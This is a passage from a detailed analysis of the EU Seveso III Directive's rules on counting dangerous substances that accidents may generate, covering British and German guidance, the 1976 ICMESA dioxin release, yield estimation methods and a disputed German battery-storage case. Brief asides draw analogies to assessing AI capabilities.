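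The criterion is also quite easy to meet, and an accident at a smaller site could meet it without being a disaster. *Lower tier sites* (Wood, 2023), a presentation for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, includes three releases of raw biogas at lower-tier plants among the major accidents of 2022. All three were triggered by natural events. They are listed because each exceeded 5% of the qualifying quantity, and the presentation mentions no injuries.

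Official statistics on major accidents don't show how often serious accidents happen at sites below the qualifying quantities, because only an accident at a Seveso site can count as major. BARPI recorded 25 major accidents in France from 2016 to 2025. It also has a broader category of accidents, which covers any event that harmed people, property or the environment in ways the environmental code guards against. In 2025 it recorded 74 of these at Seveso sites and 442 at other regulated sites, so about six in seven were outside the Directive's scope.

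Far more sites fall outside the Directive, though. According to the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Bilan de l'action 2025 de l'inspection des installations classées* (2026), France has about 40,900 sites that need authorisation or registration, of which 1,299 are Seveso sites. Seveso sites therefore had roughly 5.7 accidents per hundred sites, compared with at most 1.1 per hundred for the others. Much of the accident total consists of farm fires, waste fires and spills, and Seveso operators may report more diligently. Still, the figures fit the idea that the quantities identify sites where accidents are more likely.

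Upper-tier sites have also long predominated in accident reports. The European Commission's *Report on the application in the Member States of Directive 96/82/EC* (2017) puts about 70% of major accidents from 2000 to 2014 at such sites, but the pattern varies by industry. According to Wood, lower-tier sites have accounted for 10% of major accidents in general chemicals since 2000, but 74% in power supply.

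In the early hours of 10 May 2025, a fire at a warehouse outside the Directive in Vilanova i la Geltrú, near Barcelona, burned through a site holding 70 tonnes of chlorine tablets for swimming pools and gave off a toxic cloud. *Spain* (Silk, 2025) reports that the authorities told some 160,000 people to stay indoors, and Newsday (2025) reports that the order lasted seven hours for those nearest the fire. *Incident Núvol Tòxic CLOR, Vilanova I la Geltrú, 10 maig 2025* (Torres and Satorra, 2025), a presentation by Catalonia's emergency medical service, marks the warehouse as "No Seveso". Three people needed medical attention, none for anything very serious. The accident confined more than eighty times as many people as the fire near Marseille, which France is reporting as a major accident.

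Torres and Satorra do not explain why the warehouse was outside the Directive. Pool tablets of this kind are often oxidising solids as well as very toxic to aquatic life. The lower-tier sum for 70 tonnes would be 0.7 if only the aquatic hazard counted. If the tablets were also oxidising solids, the sum for physical hazards would be 70/50 = 1.4, and the warehouse should have been a lower-tier site. Vilanova may therefore be an example of a dangerous site below the qualifying quantities, or of one that somebody had classified or counted wrongly.

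Regulators have a good answer to some of these criticisms. The summation rule is meant only to determine whether the Directive applies, not to measure risk, and the safety report then has to evaluate what the Expert Group calls the "true hazard". On this view, it matters little that the sum ignores layout and interactions, because an upper-tier operator has to analyse both anyway.

This answer works only for upper-tier sites, because lower-tier sites do not write a safety report. A site with a sum of 0.9 has no duties under the Directive. If the invented site keeps bleach beside acid, Seveso III does not oblige its operator to tell anyone, unless the chlorine the two could produce brings the site into scope.

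How much this matters depends on other laws. France authorises or registers tens of thousands of sites that Seveso does not cover, and British operators already have to write risk assessments under other health and safety legislation. Catalonia's emergency plan for chemical accidents includes industrial sites outside Seveso if they have dangerous substances, according to EIC's *Gestió d'emergències en accidents greus* (2023). The plan therefore applied to the fire at Vilanova, even though the Directive had not required the warehouse to prepare for one.

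## Deciding which generated substances it is reasonable to foresee

If only an accident would produce a substance, the operator has to imagine the accident before counting the substance. The hypothetical water-treatment site would reach the lower tier with one more tonne of chlorine. If the operator ought to foresee its bleach mixing with acid and releasing chlorine, the site may fall under the Directive without any change to its stock.

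### The words of Article 3(12)

The European Parliament and Council put the test inside the definition of "presence of dangerous substances". Each phrase in it does some work:

- *Reasonable to foresee* sets an objective standard. It concerns what an operator should foresee, so an operator who never considered the matter gains nothing by it. The Directive attaches no probability to the phrase.
- *May be generated* keeps the standard fairly low. The operator has to foresee only that the substance could form.
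- *Loss of control of the processes* has no definition of its own. Nothing in the phrase limits the cause, so a fire that spreads from a neighbour's site could presumably qualify.
- *Including storage activities* extends the test to places where nobody is making anything. The Directive defines storage as keeping substances for warehousing, safe custody or stock.
- *In any installation within the establishment* covers pipework, docks and private railway sidings as well as reactors and warehouses. It leaves open whether the operator should assume that one installation fails at a time or several together.

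The better view is that generated substances go into the sums like any others, even in amounts below their qualifying quantities. The definition ends by requiring quantities "equal to or exceeding the qualifying quantities", which read literally would exclude 9 tonnes of chlorine from an accident, because the lower-tier quantity is 10 tonnes. But the phrase applies equally to substances in stock, and operators have to add up stocks that are below their qualifying quantities. The literal reading would exclude those stocks too and leave the summation rule with nothing to add.

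Deciding what is foreseeable is also partly a judgement about risk, which the rest of the tiering procedure leaves out. A stored tonne of chlorine counts however unlikely it is to escape, but a tonne that would exist only after an accident counts only if the accident is foreseeable enough.

### How the wording changed

The first Seveso law, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), required manufacturers to notify the authorities if listed substances were involved in an activity, or if "it is recognized that they may be involved". The notification had to describe the forms that substances could take under foreseeable abnormal conditions. But the text did not clearly bring a site into scope on the basis of substances that an accident might produce.

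The European Commission's 1994 draft of Seveso II covered sites where dangerous substances were present in the listed quantities or "likely to be produced as a result of an accident". This wording set a high threshold for likelihood but covered a broad range of accidents, including warehouse fires.

Ministers reversed both choices in the final text, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996). It counted substances that "it is believed may be generated" when an operator loses control of an "industrial chemical process". This wording lowered the required likelihood but covered fewer kinds of accident. It also left unclear whose belief mattered, so an operator who had never considered the question could argue that nobody believed the substances might be generated.

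The same directive contained a second test in its definition of a dangerous substance, which included those that it is "reasonable to suppose may be generated in the event of accident". The law had therefore contained a standard of reasonableness since 1996, and it applied to accidents of every kind. But this standard didn't settle a site's tier, which depended on whether a substance was "present" as defined in a different article. A poison that would form in a warehouse fire could meet the definition of a "dangerous substance" without counting as "present".

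The European Commission kept both formulas in its 2010 draft of Seveso III but moved one of them. The European Parliament's environment committee pushed to include storage. Its amendment, in the Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a directive* (2011), kept the word "believed" but would have added substances generated during "another severe incident within a storage facility or installation". The committee reasoned that the cause was irrelevant because a warehouse fire could do as much damage as a runaway process.

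"Reasonable to foresee" must have entered the text after that, during negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Council of the European Union's March press release, *Council and the European Parliament reach informal agreement* (2012), lists the law's scope among the key issues but gives no reason for the new phrase. Parliament approved the compromise in June by 593 votes to 12, according to the European Parliament's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances* (2012).

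The negotiators most likely merged the two tests of 1996. The final definition of a dangerous substance no longer mentions accidents, and "reasonable to foresee" is close to the earlier "reasonable to suppose". If they did merge the tests, the new wording tidied up the text and incidentally removed the problem of whose belief counts, and the extension to storage was the only change that anyone argued for in public. That extension has turned out to matter a good deal, including for sites that hold many batteries.

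The EU has given operators little help in applying the phrase. The European Commission's *Directive 2012/18/EC* (2016), an earlier edition of the Expert Group's answers, covers about forty questions, none of them about generated substances. The EU's Court of Justice also seems not to have ruled on the point. National authorities have had to work out their own tests, and Britain's is very different from Germany's.

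### Britain's test

HSE confirms that a site whose stocks are all below the qualifying quantities can still come into scope because of what it might generate. It treats "reasonable to foresee" as an existing concept in British law, meaning something an average person believes could or might happen. This covers a range of possibilities, and HSE declines to tie it to a fixed likelihood.

HSE suggests that operators first identify the possible losses of control, then decide which are reasonable to foresee. In the second step, they can consider a scenario's size and effects as well as its probability. They can start from risk assessments they have already written under other safety laws. They may also ask the regulator's inspectors for a view, but the operators remain responsible for the answer.

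HSE's example resembles the invented site. An operator stores large quantities of two substances that would produce a noxious gas if they mixed. Whether the gas is reasonable to foresee could depend on how close together the substances are, and on whether they are in large single volumes or many small packages. The water-treatment company would struggle to call mixing unforeseeable if it has a bulk tank of bleach beside a bulk tank of hydrochloric acid. If the acid is in small bottles in another building, a large release of chlorine is much harder to foresee.

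This approach uses local facts well. Its weakness is that the average person can easily foresee a warehouse fire but probably can't say what burning pesticides give off. It would make more sense to judge which accidents are foreseeable by what the average person knows, and which substances they would produce by what a competent chemist knows. HSE doesn't draw that distinction, but it does expect operators to do the analysis, which implies more knowledge than the average person has.

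HSE also accepts that operators may legitimately reach different conclusions in similar circumstances, and says this should not count as inconsistency. Judgements do vary in this way, but that makes them harder to agree on than tonnage. An operator and a worried neighbour could both reason carefully about which substances it is reasonable to foresee and still put the same site in different tiers.

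### Germany's test

The German Commission on Process Safety, an expert body that advises the federal government, offers a more structured method in its recommendations, KAS-43. It interprets the test as covering whatever "reasonably cannot be excluded". A German operator therefore needs a reason to leave a scenario out, rather than looking for a reason to include it as a British operator does.

KAS-43 lists the kinds of installation where generated substances are a concern, which gives operators a starting point. For a listed installation, the operator considers what could go wrong and what would prevent it. The operator excludes a scenario if two independent engineered safeguards protect against it, or a single safeguard that is inherently safe.

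An engineered safeguard is equipment such as an automatic valve or an emergency cooling system. Two safeguards are independent only if the same fault can't disable both, so two alarms that rely on one thermometer count as one. An inherently safe measure works because of how the plant is built, without anything having to switch on. Procedures and training get no credit.

Suppose the main danger at the invented site is that a tanker driver could pump acid into the bleach tank by mistake. If the only safeguards are a warning sign and a well-trained driver, the operator should still include the scenario in the calculation. If the acid hose physically can't connect to the bleach tank, the operator has a good case for leaving the scenario out. Two inspectors who looked at the hose would probably agree with each other, but they couldn't be expected to agree about a driver's training.

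Under German enforcement guidance, an operator has to consider generated substances only if listed dangerous substances are already present in normal operation above 2% of a qualifying quantity. Ordinary warehouses therefore don't have to analyse what their contents would give off in a fire.

The Directive gives some support for this precondition. Article 3(12) refers to loss of control in an "installation", which is defined as a place where dangerous substances are produced, used, handled or stored. A store of harmless goods is arguably not an installation. But that argument only requires *some* dangerous substance to be present. The 2% figure comes from the 2% rule, which has a different purpose. A large store of harmless material could produce a lot of poison in a fire, and the precondition would exclude it because it poses little danger on an ordinary day.

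### The accident of 1976

The Seveso accident is a natural test for these rules, because its dioxin was an unintended product.

ICMESA belonged to Givaudan, a Swiss subsidiary of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. ICMESA's reactor made trichlorophenol by heating tetrachlorobenzene with caustic soda in the solvent ethylene glycol. Workers normally finished a batch by distilling off about half the glycol and then adding water, which cooled the mixture.

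The batch of 9 July 1976 started late. Early on Saturday 10 July, with only about 15% of the glycol removed, the night shift stopped the distillation, turned off the heating and the stirrer, and went home for the weekend without adding the water. The mixture was at about 158°C. Roughly six and a half hours later, rising pressure broke the reactor's bursting disc, a thin plate designed to give way before the vessel does. The contents vented through the roof because there was no tank to catch them.

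Nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed chloracne, a severe skin disease caused by dioxins. The authorities did not learn that the cloud contained TCDD until about ten days after the release, and some days later they began evacuating the worst-affected area, where more than 700 people lived.

Reactors making trichlorophenol had already run out of control at Nitro in West Virginia in 1949, Ludwigshafen in 1953, Amsterdam in 1963 and Bolsover in England in 1968, and workers had developed chloracne after each accident. Researchers in Hamburg identified TCDD as a cause of the disease in 1957. In 1971, after the Bolsover explosion, the chemist M. H. Milnes reported in *Nature* that the reaction mixture begins to decompose at about 230°C, giving off heat and forming TCDD.

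The ICMESA batch was unsafe even though the figure of 230°C seemed to leave a safety margin of more than 70 degrees. The Italian chemists Cardillo and Girelli later found, around 1980, that the mixture starts to heat itself slowly at about 185°C. In 1981, the engineer T. G. Theofanous proposed in *Nature* how part of the batch could have become that hot with the heating off.

In his explanation, the reactor was heated by exhaust steam from a turbine, normally at about 190°C. As the rest of the site closed down for the weekend, the load on the turbine fell and its exhaust temperature rose to about 300°C. The liquid kept the lower part of the reactor wall relatively cool, but the wall above the liquid became very hot. Once the stirrer was off, heat from that part of the wall passed into the top few centimetres of the mixture and stayed there. That layer became hot enough for the slow reaction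 to begin, and the reaction then accelerated for hours while the building was empty. Later accounts of the accident have generally accepted this reconstruction.

### Would the rule have caught it?

The rule did not exist in 1976, so applying it to ICMESA can only be a thought experiment. Article 3(12) requires an operator to foresee that control of the process might be lost and that a dangerous substance might then form, but not how this would happen. Nobody at ICMESA could have foreseen the sequence of events that Theofanous described. However, four earlier runaways in the same process were ample warning that control might be lost, and the published chemistry established that a dangerous substance might then form. On foreseeability alone, the rule would have covered the substance generated at ICMESA.

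The British test would therefore have included the scenario, at least if applied by someone who knew the industry's record. An average resident of Meda would not have foreseen it, having never heard of TCDD.

The site would probably have met the German precondition. Trichlorophenol is now classified in category E1, for which 2% of the lower-tier quantity is 2 tonnes. A single batch started with about 2 tonnes of tetrachlorobenzene, and the site presumably had more raw material or product in stock.

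KAS-43's treatment of safeguards is a harder test, because some of the reactor's safeguards would have received no credit under it. Adding water at the end of a batch was a procedure, and nobody followed it on the day of the accident. The bursting disc protected the vessel by releasing its contents over the neighbours.

The steam could reach 300°C, and the mixture could start to heat itself at 185°C. Without knowing this, an operator could have argued in good faith, but wrongly, that the plant was inherently safe because steam at 190°C can't heat a mixture to 230°C. Limiting the temperature of the heat source is a standard way to make a process inherently safer, so the argument would have looked strong given the knowledge of the time. Under KAS-43 a single inherently safe measure is enough, so the operator might have been able to exclude the scenario.

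Requiring two engineered safeguards would not necessarily have been better. Two separate cut-outs, both set to act just below 230°C, would have been mechanically independent but based on the same mistake. Independence protects against equipment failure but does much less against a false belief about the chemistry, which is the error that matters most when a rule depends on foresight.

Quantity also matters, because dioxins count only from 1 kg, the upper-tier quantity. In normal production TCDD was an impurity measured in parts per million, which would come to grams in a batch of this size. An operator who extrapolated from normal production would have concluded that the site was far below the threshold. To arrive at a figure of a kilogram, the operator would have had to estimate how much TCDD would form in a runaway reaction, which is a separate and harder calculation.

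Seveso is a favourable case for the rule because similar accidents had happened before it. The 1949 accident at Nitro is less favourable. Chemists did not identify TCDD as a cause of chloracne until eight years later, so the operator could not have found it in any list or reasonably foreseen which substance would be generated, or in what quantity. The rule works well after several accidents of the same kind, but hardly at all for the first. How far the precedent applies to a new AI capability will depend a good deal on whether the capability is more like Seveso or Nitro.

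### Arguing a site out of scope

One objection to crediting safeguards is that operators can use them to argue that the Directive doesn't apply to them. They can't do this for stored substances, however good the tank. It would be strange if an automatic valve could remove generated chlorine from the calculation when it makes no difference to how stored chlorine is counted.

The objection is stronger because the duty to prove to the authority that all necessary measures are in place applies only to sites within the Directive. An operator who decides that two safeguards remove a scenario, and that the site is therefore out of scope, has nothing to notify. Nobody has to inspect those safeguards under Seveso, and if one breaks down, the site may come into scope without anyone noticing.

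Regulators can reply that some filter is unavoidable. Almost anything that burns gives off something toxic, and a rule that ignored safeguards could cover a huge number of ordinary warehouses. The wording also supports them. Lawmakers applied a foreseeability test to generated substances but not to substances actually on the site, so they must have meant to leave out some possible accidents. Whether an accident is foreseeable surely depends in part on what is there to prevent it. HSE's method also gives credit for safeguards, though less openly, when it lets the distance between two tanks affect the answer. KAS-43 at least limits the credit to hardware that an inspector can go and look at.

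These are good reasons for giving credit for safeguards, but they don't justify letting operators decide on that credit without review. The European Commission's 2010 draft would have allowed exemptions for individual sites, but only if the authority was satisfied that conditions on the site made a major accident impossible. The member state would also have had to give its reasons and send the Commission a list of the exempted sites. Lawmakers dropped the exemption even with those checks. An operator who gives credit for safeguards when deciding which generated substances it is reasonable to foresee can get much the same result without asking anyone.

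Other laws reduce the problem in practice. Many German chemical installations need a permit, and the authority that issues it may see the analysis anyway. British operators have risk assessments that an inspector can ask for. If operators rely on safeguards to stay out of scope, a more direct remedy would be to make them send the authority a short statement of the scenarios they excluded and the equipment that justifies excluding them. ICMESA's statement would have had to include the temperature of the steam, which someone could then have measured, including at the weekend.

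## Estimating how much would be generated

A foreseeable accident changes a site's tier only if it would generate enough of a dangerous substance, so the operator needs to estimate that mass in tonnes. It depends on how much material the accident would involve and on the *yield*, which is the mass of product formed per unit mass of material that burns or decomposes. Chemistry sets a firm upper limit on the yield. For a more precise estimate, operators have to rely on agreed conventions for fires and on experiments for runaway reactions.

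### The upper limit from mass balance

Chemical reactions don't create atoms, so a product can't contain more of an element than the starting materials did. A kilogram of fluorine, for example, can become at most about 1.05 kg of hydrogen fluoride, because a fluorine atom weighs about 19 times as much as the hydrogen atom it bonds with. This limit holds however badly the accident goes, so the operator can calculate it without knowing the temperature or the air supply.

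If the most that could form of every product is far below the qualifying quantities, the operator needs no further estimate. A high limit is much less informative, as the Seveso accident shows. Forming one molecule of the dioxin TCDD takes two molecules of tetrachlorobenzene, so the ICMESA batch, which started with about 2 tonnes of tetrachlorobenzene, could in principle have produced 1.5 tonnes of TCDD. About 2.5 kg escaped, so the limit was some 600 times the amount released. But less than 0.1% of the raw material had to turn into TCDD to reach the qualifying quantity of 1 kg, so nobody could safely have assumed that the yield would be too small to matter.

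AI training has no known equivalent of this limit. Nobody can prove an upper limit on a model's ability in a given field from the training data and computation alone.

### Chlorine at the invented site

The hypothetical water-treatment company has 21 tonnes of bleach containing 12.5% sodium hypochlorite, or about 2.6 tonnes of the pure compound. If a driver pumps hydrochloric acid into the tank, the two react as follows:

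NaOCl + 2HCl → NaCl + H₂O + Cl₂

Each molecule of hypochlorite gives one molecule of chlorine, which is slightly lighter (70.9 units against 74.4), so the tank could generate about 2.5 tonnes of chlorine. Without knowing the reaction, we could only count the chlorine atoms in the hypochlorite and the acid. That would give a looser limit of 3.75 tonnes, because a third of those atoms end up in common salt.

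| Lower-tier sum | Stock only | With generated chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4/10 + 20/50 = 0.8 | 6.5/10 + 20/50 = 1.05 |
| Physical | 4/10 = 0.4 | 6.5/10 = 0.65 |
| Environmental | 4/10 + 50/100 = 0.9 | 6.5/10 + 29/100 = 0.94 |

The health sum exceeds 1, so the site becomes lower-tier. The upper-tier sums are still no higher than about 0.4.

In the environmental sum, the stock of category E1 substances falls from 50 tonnes to 29, because the reaction uses up the bleach. Under KAS-43, operators may not count both the substance used up and its product in one category. Without that rule, the sum would be 6.5/10 + 50/100 = 1.15, but a site cannot hold both the chlorine and the bleach that was used to make it. The rule is consistent with Note 3 to Annex I, under which operators count the maximum quantity present at any one time. The health sum needs no deduction because it never included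 the bleach.

The amount of acid on the site also limits how much chlorine an accident can generate. Using up all the bleach would take about 8.6 tonnes of 30% hydrochloric acid. The health sum reaches 1 once the accident generates 2 tonnes of chlorine, which takes about 6.9 tonnes of acid. If the company never has more than 5 tonnes of acid on the site, including deliveries, the accident can generate at most 1.5 tonnes of chlorine. The health sum is then 0.95 and the site stays outside the Directive. The site's tier can therefore depend on the size of an acid tank, although the acid adds nothing to any sum.

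KAS-43 gives no credit for procedures or training when an operator decides which accidents to include, and it would be inconsistent to give credit for them when estimating the quantity. The operator should therefore not lower the estimate on the grounds that a driver may well notice the gas and stop the pump long before 6.9 tonnes had gone in. The operator also should not subtract chlorine that would stay dissolved in the tank, because Article 3(12) covers what may be generated, whether or not it escapes.

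### The German method for fires

Estimating what a fire would generate is harder than estimating what two known liquids would generate when mixed, because a fire can produce dozens of substances, in proportions that change as it heats up or runs short of air. The first step is to work out which substances to look for. Cozzani and Zanelli do this in *Formazione di prodotti pericolosi a seguito di incidenti* by checking which elements other than carbon and hydrogen are present. In a plant that handles chlorinated solvents, the chlorine could form hydrogen chloride, chlorine gas, phosgene and dioxins.

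KAS-43 gives fixed *formation rates* for estimating the quantities. Each rate is the share of an element that the operator should assume ends up in a particular product.

| Element in the burning material | Product | Formation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | Carbon monoxide | 0.1 |
| Nitrogen | Hydrogen cyanide | 0.01 |
| Nitrogen | Nitrogen dioxide | 0.3 |
| Fluorine | Hydrogen fluoride | 1.0 |
| Chlorine | Phosgene | 0.001 |

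The rate for hydrogen fluoride is simply the mass-balance limit, since it assumes that all the fluorine is converted. The other rates assume that only part of the element is. The operator gets from a rate to a yield with the molecular formula of the burning substance:

yield = r × (a/b) × (M₁/M₀)

Here r is the formation rate, a is the number of atoms of the element in a molecule of the burning substance, and b is the number in a molecule of the product. M₁ and M₀ are the molar masses of the product and the burning substance.

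KAS-43 uses the example of bis(2-chloroethyl)amine (C₄H₉Cl₂N, molar mass about 142). It has four carbon atoms, so the yield of carbon monoxide is 0.1 × 4 × 28/142 = 0.079, or 79 kg for each tonne burned. The same calculation gives 97 kg of nitrogen dioxide and 1.9 kg of hydrogen cyanide. Phosgene has two chlorine atoms, so b is 2 and the yield is 0.7 kg.

The smallest of these yields can matter more than the largest, because the substances' qualifying quantities differ. Burning 100 tonnes would produce 7.9 tonnes of carbon monoxide, which is 16% of its lower-tier quantity as a toxic gas (50 tonnes). It would also produce 70 kg of phosgene, which is 23% of phosgene's lower-tier quantity (0.3 tonnes).

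The method also leaves some products out. Woiwode and Brückner (2025), in *Fachtechnische Stellungnahme zur Störfallrelevanz einer Lithium-Eisenphosphat-Batteriespeicheranlage am Standort Kölsa*, apply KAS-43 to a planned battery store and explain that materials containing phosphorus burn to phosphorus pentoxide, which is not counted because it is not classified as acutely toxic. Phosphine, a poison with a lower-tier quantity of only 200 kg, is left out because it would need very little oxygen to be present, a condition the method does not assume in a fire.

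### A store of unknown goods

Warehouse operators often can't supply molecular formulas, because the stock changes constantly and much of it is finished products. For these warehouses, KAS-43 provides default yields. The default for carbon monoxide is 240 mg per gram burned, whatever the goods. This is cautious, because even pure carbon would yield only 233 mg at the normal formation rate of 0.1.

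At the default yield, a fire that burns about 208 tonnes of goods produces 50 tonnes of carbon monoxide (50/0.24 = 208), which is enough on its own to make a site lower-tier. At half a tonne per pallet, 208 tonnes is about 400 pallets, and a warehouse doesn't have to be large to hold that many.

The real limit may be much lower, because carbon monoxide is flammable as well as toxic. Woiwode and Brückner count it in both the health sum and the physical sum. The lower-tier quantity for flammable gases is 10 tonnes, and a fire produces that much once about 42 tonnes have burned.

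Whether carbon monoxide in smoke should count as a flammable gas is debatable. Smoke is a mixture, and under Note 2 a mixture counts only if its concentration is within the limits for the hazard. Carbon monoxide needs a concentration of about 12.5% in air to burn, and smoke that has drifted away from a fire is far more dilute. The method treats each gas as if it were pure, which avoids the question and keeps the calculation simple. But the physical sum can then bring a site into scope because of an explosion hazard that the smoke wouldn't pose to the neighbours.

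Without the German 2% precondition, these defaults would turn a very large number of warehouses into Seveso sites. The precondition comes from LAI's *Vollzugsfragen zur Umsetzung der Seveso-III-RL im BImSchG und 12. BImSchV* (2018), guidance agreed between the federal and state authorities. Under the same guidance, generated substances can count even if the business is not already a Seveso establishment.

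The precondition also creates a sharp boundary. A warehouse containing only 300 tonnes of furniture is exempt. If the owner adds slightly more than 2 tonnes of a category E1 product, such as some pool chemicals, the carbon monoxide from burning furniture can enter the calculation. The owner may still be able to exclude the fire by citing safeguards.

### Why the rates are fixed

The formation rates look more precise than the evidence justifies. Measured rates for hydrogen cyanide run from 0.002 to 0.39. At those rates, a fire that burned 100 tonnes of the amine in the example would produce between 40 kg and 7.4 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide, compared with 190 kg at the fixed rate of 0.01.

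Fixing one value still makes sense, because an operator can't know how much air a future fire will get and could choose almost any result if the rule allowed the whole range. With a fixed rate, an operator and an inspector who agree on the stock will also agree on the yield, which restores some of the advantage that stored tonnage has. Using the highest measured rate for every combustion product would be wrong, though. Hydrogen cyanide and carbon monoxide form mainly where oxygen is short, and nitrogen dioxide mainly where it is plentiful, so the calculation would describe a fire that could not happen.

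The fixed values are not equally cautious. The rate for hydrogen fluoride is the highest possible, while the rate for hydrogen cyanide is close to the bottom of its range, so a total calculated from both is neither a worst case nor a best estimate.

Phosgene has the largest discrepancy. Cozzani and Zanelli collected published combustion experiments and calculated phosgene yields between 1.5% and 25% of the weight of the chlorinated hydrocarbons burned. They applied these yields to five accidents at a hypothetical plant making about 50,000 tonnes a year of chloroform and similar solvents. In four of them, at most a tonne of material escaped, and the phosgene came to 250 kg or less. The fifth was a fire in the storage tanks that burned 100 to 200 tonnes of solvent, which at those yields would produce 1.5 to 50 tonnes of phosgene (their table goes up to 75, which is more than 25% of 200). Even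 the lowest figure is twice the upper-tier quantity of 0.75 tonnes.

Under the KAS-43 rate, the same fire would produce roughly 0.12 to 0.26 tonnes, which is below even the lower-tier quantity. The choice of rate therefore determines whether phosgene alone puts the plant in the upper tier or in neither. The experiments are not decisive, because most of the data came from combustors and test conditions varied widely. But they suggest that when a plant's phosgene figure is just under 0.3 tonnes, it reflects a conventional rate, and a real fire could produce far more.

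Accident records don't help much in estimating quantities. Cozzani and Zanelli used a European database of 406 accidents in which dangerous products formed unexpectedly. Seven involved the solvents they were studying, and phosgene formed in all seven, but the database doesn't record how much.

The estimate also depends on how much material burns. *Auswirkungen von Gefahrstoffbränden in Gebäuden* (2017), a set of slides by one of the experts behind KAS-43, lists factors that affect how a fire in a hazardous-goods store develops, including the building's layout, how the goods are stored, the fire protection equipment and the fire brigade's response time. Suppose fire walls divide a store of 200 tonnes of unknown goods into five equal compartments. The default yield gives 48 tonnes of carbon monoxide if everything burns, but 9.6 tonnes if the walls hold and only one compartment burns. The smaller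 figure is just below the qualifying quantity for flammable gases, so whether the store reaches that quantity can depend on the assumption about the walls.

### Runaway reactions in the laboratory

The conventions for fires are little use for a runaway reaction, which may happen in a closed vessel with hardly any air. To find out what the overheated mixture turns into, someone usually has to overheat a small sample.

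The standard tool is *calorimetry*, which measures the heat a reaction gives off. In an adiabatic calorimeter, the sample loses almost none of its heat. This imitates a large reactor, which cools slowly because it has little surface for its volume. Results include the *adiabatic temperature rise*, which is how much the mixture would heat itself if no heat escaped, and T_D24, the temperature from which a runaway would take 24 hours to reach its fastest rate.

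*Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process* (2025) reports an adiabatic temperature rise of 82°C and a T_D24 of 96°C for the nitration. For quenching, the next step, the rise was 197°C and the T_D24 was only 38°C, which means it could run away within a day starting from a temperature reached on a hot afternoon. An operator who studied only the nitration would have missed the more dangerous step.

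These figures indicate whether a mixture will run away and how fast and how far it will heat up, but not which substances it will produce. *Il rischio intrinseco dovuto alla formazione indesiderata di prodotti pericolosi*, by Barontini, Zanelli and colleagues, therefore describes three standard procedures, for different kinds of accident, that combine heating experiments with chemical analysis.

| Procedure | Accident it imitates | Sample | Temperature | Pressure |
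|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing a sample as it heats, with infrared analysis of the gases | Fire or overheating | 1–50 mg | 25–1,600°C | Atmospheric |
| Heating in a fixed-bed reactor | Fire or overheating | 0.02–2 g | 25–1,000°C | Atmospheric |
| Adiabatic calorimetry | Runaway reaction | 0.5–50 g | 25–400°C | Up to 140 bar |

Each procedure can miss important products. Infrared analysis can't detect molecules made of two identical atoms, such as hydrogen, bromine and chlorine, so on its own it would miss the gas that the invented site has to count. In the fixed-bed reactor, researchers can address this by passing the gas through a solution that absorbs particular substances and analysing the solution. The first procedure also misses heavy molecules, including dioxins. Researchers can find these with the other two procedures by recovering the residue and using chromatography to separate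 its ingredients.

In the ICMESA process, 2 tonnes of tetrachlorobenzene would produce 1 kg of TCDD at a yield of half a milligram per gram. Modern chromatography can easily detect TCDD at that level in a sample of a few grams, if somebody thinks to look for it.

A mixture that would run away in a larger quantity may also not do so in a small sample. *Oxidation characteristic and thermal runaway of isoprene* (2023) reports tests in a small pressure vessel. Mixtures with 1.3 or 1.6 parts of oxygen to one of isoprene did not run away. With two parts of oxygen, the mixture suddenly began to heat up by about 16°C a minute when it reached about 80°C. A mixture with equal parts also ran away when the researchers used more of it, though still with less than half a gram of isoprene. If such small differences in quantity matter, a laboratory test without a runaway is weak evidence about a tank of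 several tonnes.

A test also reproduces only the conditions its experimenter chose. At ICMESA, according to the usual reconstruction, heat collected in the top few centimetres of an unstirred batch. A calorimeter that heated a uniform sample to the batch's average temperature would have shown no runaway. To find the danger, the experimenter would have had to test the mixture at temperatures nobody expected it to reach.

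The ingredients may also differ from those intended. Hobbs, in *Abstracts of the 2023 49th Annual NATAS Conference*, describes a drum of radioactive waste that overheated in an underground repository in New Mexico in February 2014. The waste contained nitric acid, and workers should have packed it with an inorganic absorbent but used an organic cat litter, possibly because someone confused "organic" with "inorganic" in the instructions. The litter reacted with the acid. Tests of the intended mixture would not have revealed the problem. Researchers can deliberately add likely contaminants to their tests, but only those they think of. *Thermal Hazard Evaluation of Cumene Hydroperoxide-Metal Ion Mixture* (2016), for example, compares how an unstable peroxide decomposes alone and with three metal salts.

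Nobody can test every substance, so it makes sense to screen them on paper before laboratory testing. *Assessing the inherent safety of substances* (Barontini and Zanelli, 2006) starts from the decomposition products that suppliers list in safety data sheets, and finds that these can greatly change how hazardous a substance appears. *Accidental scenarios in the loss of control of chemical processes* (Barontini, 2009) supports a similar screening method by applying it to chemical systems that had already had accidents of this kind. That is a reasonable check, but it can't show how well the method would work for a reaction that has never gone wrong.

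The EU has not required operators to use any of these procedures to count generated substances. Barontini and colleagues noted in 2006 that there was still no established method for estimating the quantities, thirty years after Seveso and ten years after the law first required them. An operator with no test results could use the mass-balance limit as a default. For ICMESA that would have meant counting 1.5 tonnes of dioxin, which would have given the company a strong reason to pay for experiments that could justify a lower figure.

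## A disputed case: grid-scale lithium-ion batteries

A grid-scale battery stores electricity for the power network, usually in rows of shipping containers full of lithium-ion cells. In normal use the cells stay sealed, and the site may hold almost nothing that counts towards a qualifying quantity. But if the cells burn, they can give off carbon monoxide and hydrogen fluoride, which is extremely toxic. Whether a battery site falls under the Directive therefore depends almost entirely on the generated-substances rule, and people disagree about whether these sites are covered even when they agree about the chemistry.

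A German project shows why. Developers plan to build a battery store at Kölsa, in Brandenburg, on farmland beside a substation and about 500 metres from the nearest houses. The construction company K&P Kramer & Plaček commissioned the engineering consultancy GICON to assess whether Germany's Seveso rules would apply. Woiwode and Brückner, who wrote the assessment, concluded in December 2025 that the rules would not apply. Woiwode is an officially recognised safety expert, but the client presumably preferred this answer, so their reasoning is worth checking.

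### Is a battery a substance?

Woiwode and Brückner first argue that a battery is an *article* rather than a substance. Chemicals law defines an article as an object whose shape, surface or design determines its function more than its chemical composition does. Articles generally have no CLP classification and therefore no qualifying quantity. The two engineers accept that the *electrolyte*, the liquid through which charge moves inside a cell, can be flammable and harmful to water. But it can't readily escape from a sealed cell, so they count no dangerous substances as present in normal operation.

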